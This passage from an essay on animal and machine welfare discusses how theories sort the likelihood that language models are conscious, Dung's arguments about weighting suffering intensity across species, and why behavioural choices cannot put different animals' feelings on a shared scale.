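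Chandaria and colleagues apply a similar method to newer models. They sort theories by how closely one has to look at a system to find what matters for consciousness. For some theories, outward behaviour is enough. Others require certain computations, a certain physical pattern of causes, a living body, or a particular relationship between a body and its surroundings. The probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they interpreted the evidence. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't an empirical finding. The figures are also probabilities that a model is conscious, not measures of how much consciousness it has compared with a person.

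Dung and Newen's animal scores mix how likely an animal is to have an ability with how strong that ability is. A score of 1 for reasoning could mean that an animal reasons a little, or that it may reason very well but few people have tested it. It would be clearer to report how strong each ability seems to be and, separately, how good the evidence is.

### Choosing between lions and fish

To show why we sometimes need to compare species, Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, gives the example of a zookeeper who can afford to improve either the aquarium or the lions' enclosure. The zookeeper could learn from profiles of lions and fish how the animals' experiences differ, but not which animals would benefit more.

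Some decisions don't require such a comparison. Birch has proposed that animal protection laws should cover a whole order of animals, such as octopuses, once there is credible evidence that one species in it shows at least one sign of good or bad feelings. Lawmakers following this rule need only judge whether feelings are likely to be present. But when helping one species means not helping another, we also have to consider how good or bad each animal's life can be.

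This is a reason to want a common scale, though not necessarily one of consciousness. Dung assumes the wellbeing of most animals consists of conscious experiences, but argues that some kinds of experience matter far more than others. He imagines beings that perceive their surroundings in great detail but never move and never feel anything good or bad. In his view, even if their lives can go better or worse, we should almost always relieve an animal's pain or fear instead of improving what these beings perceive. He thinks the intensity of good and bad feelings matters most, and that perceptual richness hardly matters except where it makes other feelings possible.

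People's intuitions seem to follow a different pattern. *Dimensions of Moral Status* describes two online studies in which signs of rich, complex vision strongly increased how conscious participants thought a being was and how much moral concern they felt for it. Signs of self-awareness had less effect. If Dung is right, people who judge by visual sophistication may give too little weight to animals that suffer greatly but have poor vision.

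Ranking animals by how much they can suffer could reverse their order on a scale of consciousness. Most people would treat low unity as a reason to give an octopus a lower consciousness score. But Dung points out that if its lack of unity means it contains several subjects, we might have to add their wellbeing together, and the octopus could then have more at stake than an animal with one point of view. The speed of experience may also matter. Chickens can see a light flicker at up to 87 flashes a second, against 60 for humans, which is weak evidence that they fit more moments of experience into a minute. If so, a minute of equally intense pain might be worse for the chicken.

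Intensity of feeling is the dimension on which every species scored 0 for lack of a method. An animal's choices show how it weighs one thing against another. The rats' trade-offs between sugar and cold resemble the trade-offs between money and waiting in conjoint measurement. Dung accepts that choices could put one animal's preferences on an interval scale, but they can't give two animals a shared unit. Suppose that a rat's pleasure from a drink has a strength of 6 and its discomfort from the cold has a strength of 5, so it goes in. If all its feelings were three times as strong, the strengths would be 18 and 15, and it would still go in. The same is true of every other choice it makes, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a rat's feelings are generally three times as strong as a crab's.

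The size of that factor could determine where money should go. In Dung's example, the suffering of farmed salmon is three times as bad if their wellbeing is −9 rather than −3. He hopes brain measurements will eventually help, but leaves open whether the different kinds of wellbeing can be combined into one number. For machines, we would also need the probability that a system can suffer. A 10% chance might justify some precautions, but to calculate the system's expected suffering, we would have to multiply that 10% by an amount nobody knows how to measure.

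A scale of suffering would therefore face some of the same problems as a scale of consciousness. Its one advantage is that we can already use parts of it within a species. A zookeeper could find out how much the cold bothers a lion, and whether the lion would gain more from a heater or a new toy, by offering it a favourite object in a room that gets steadily colder.
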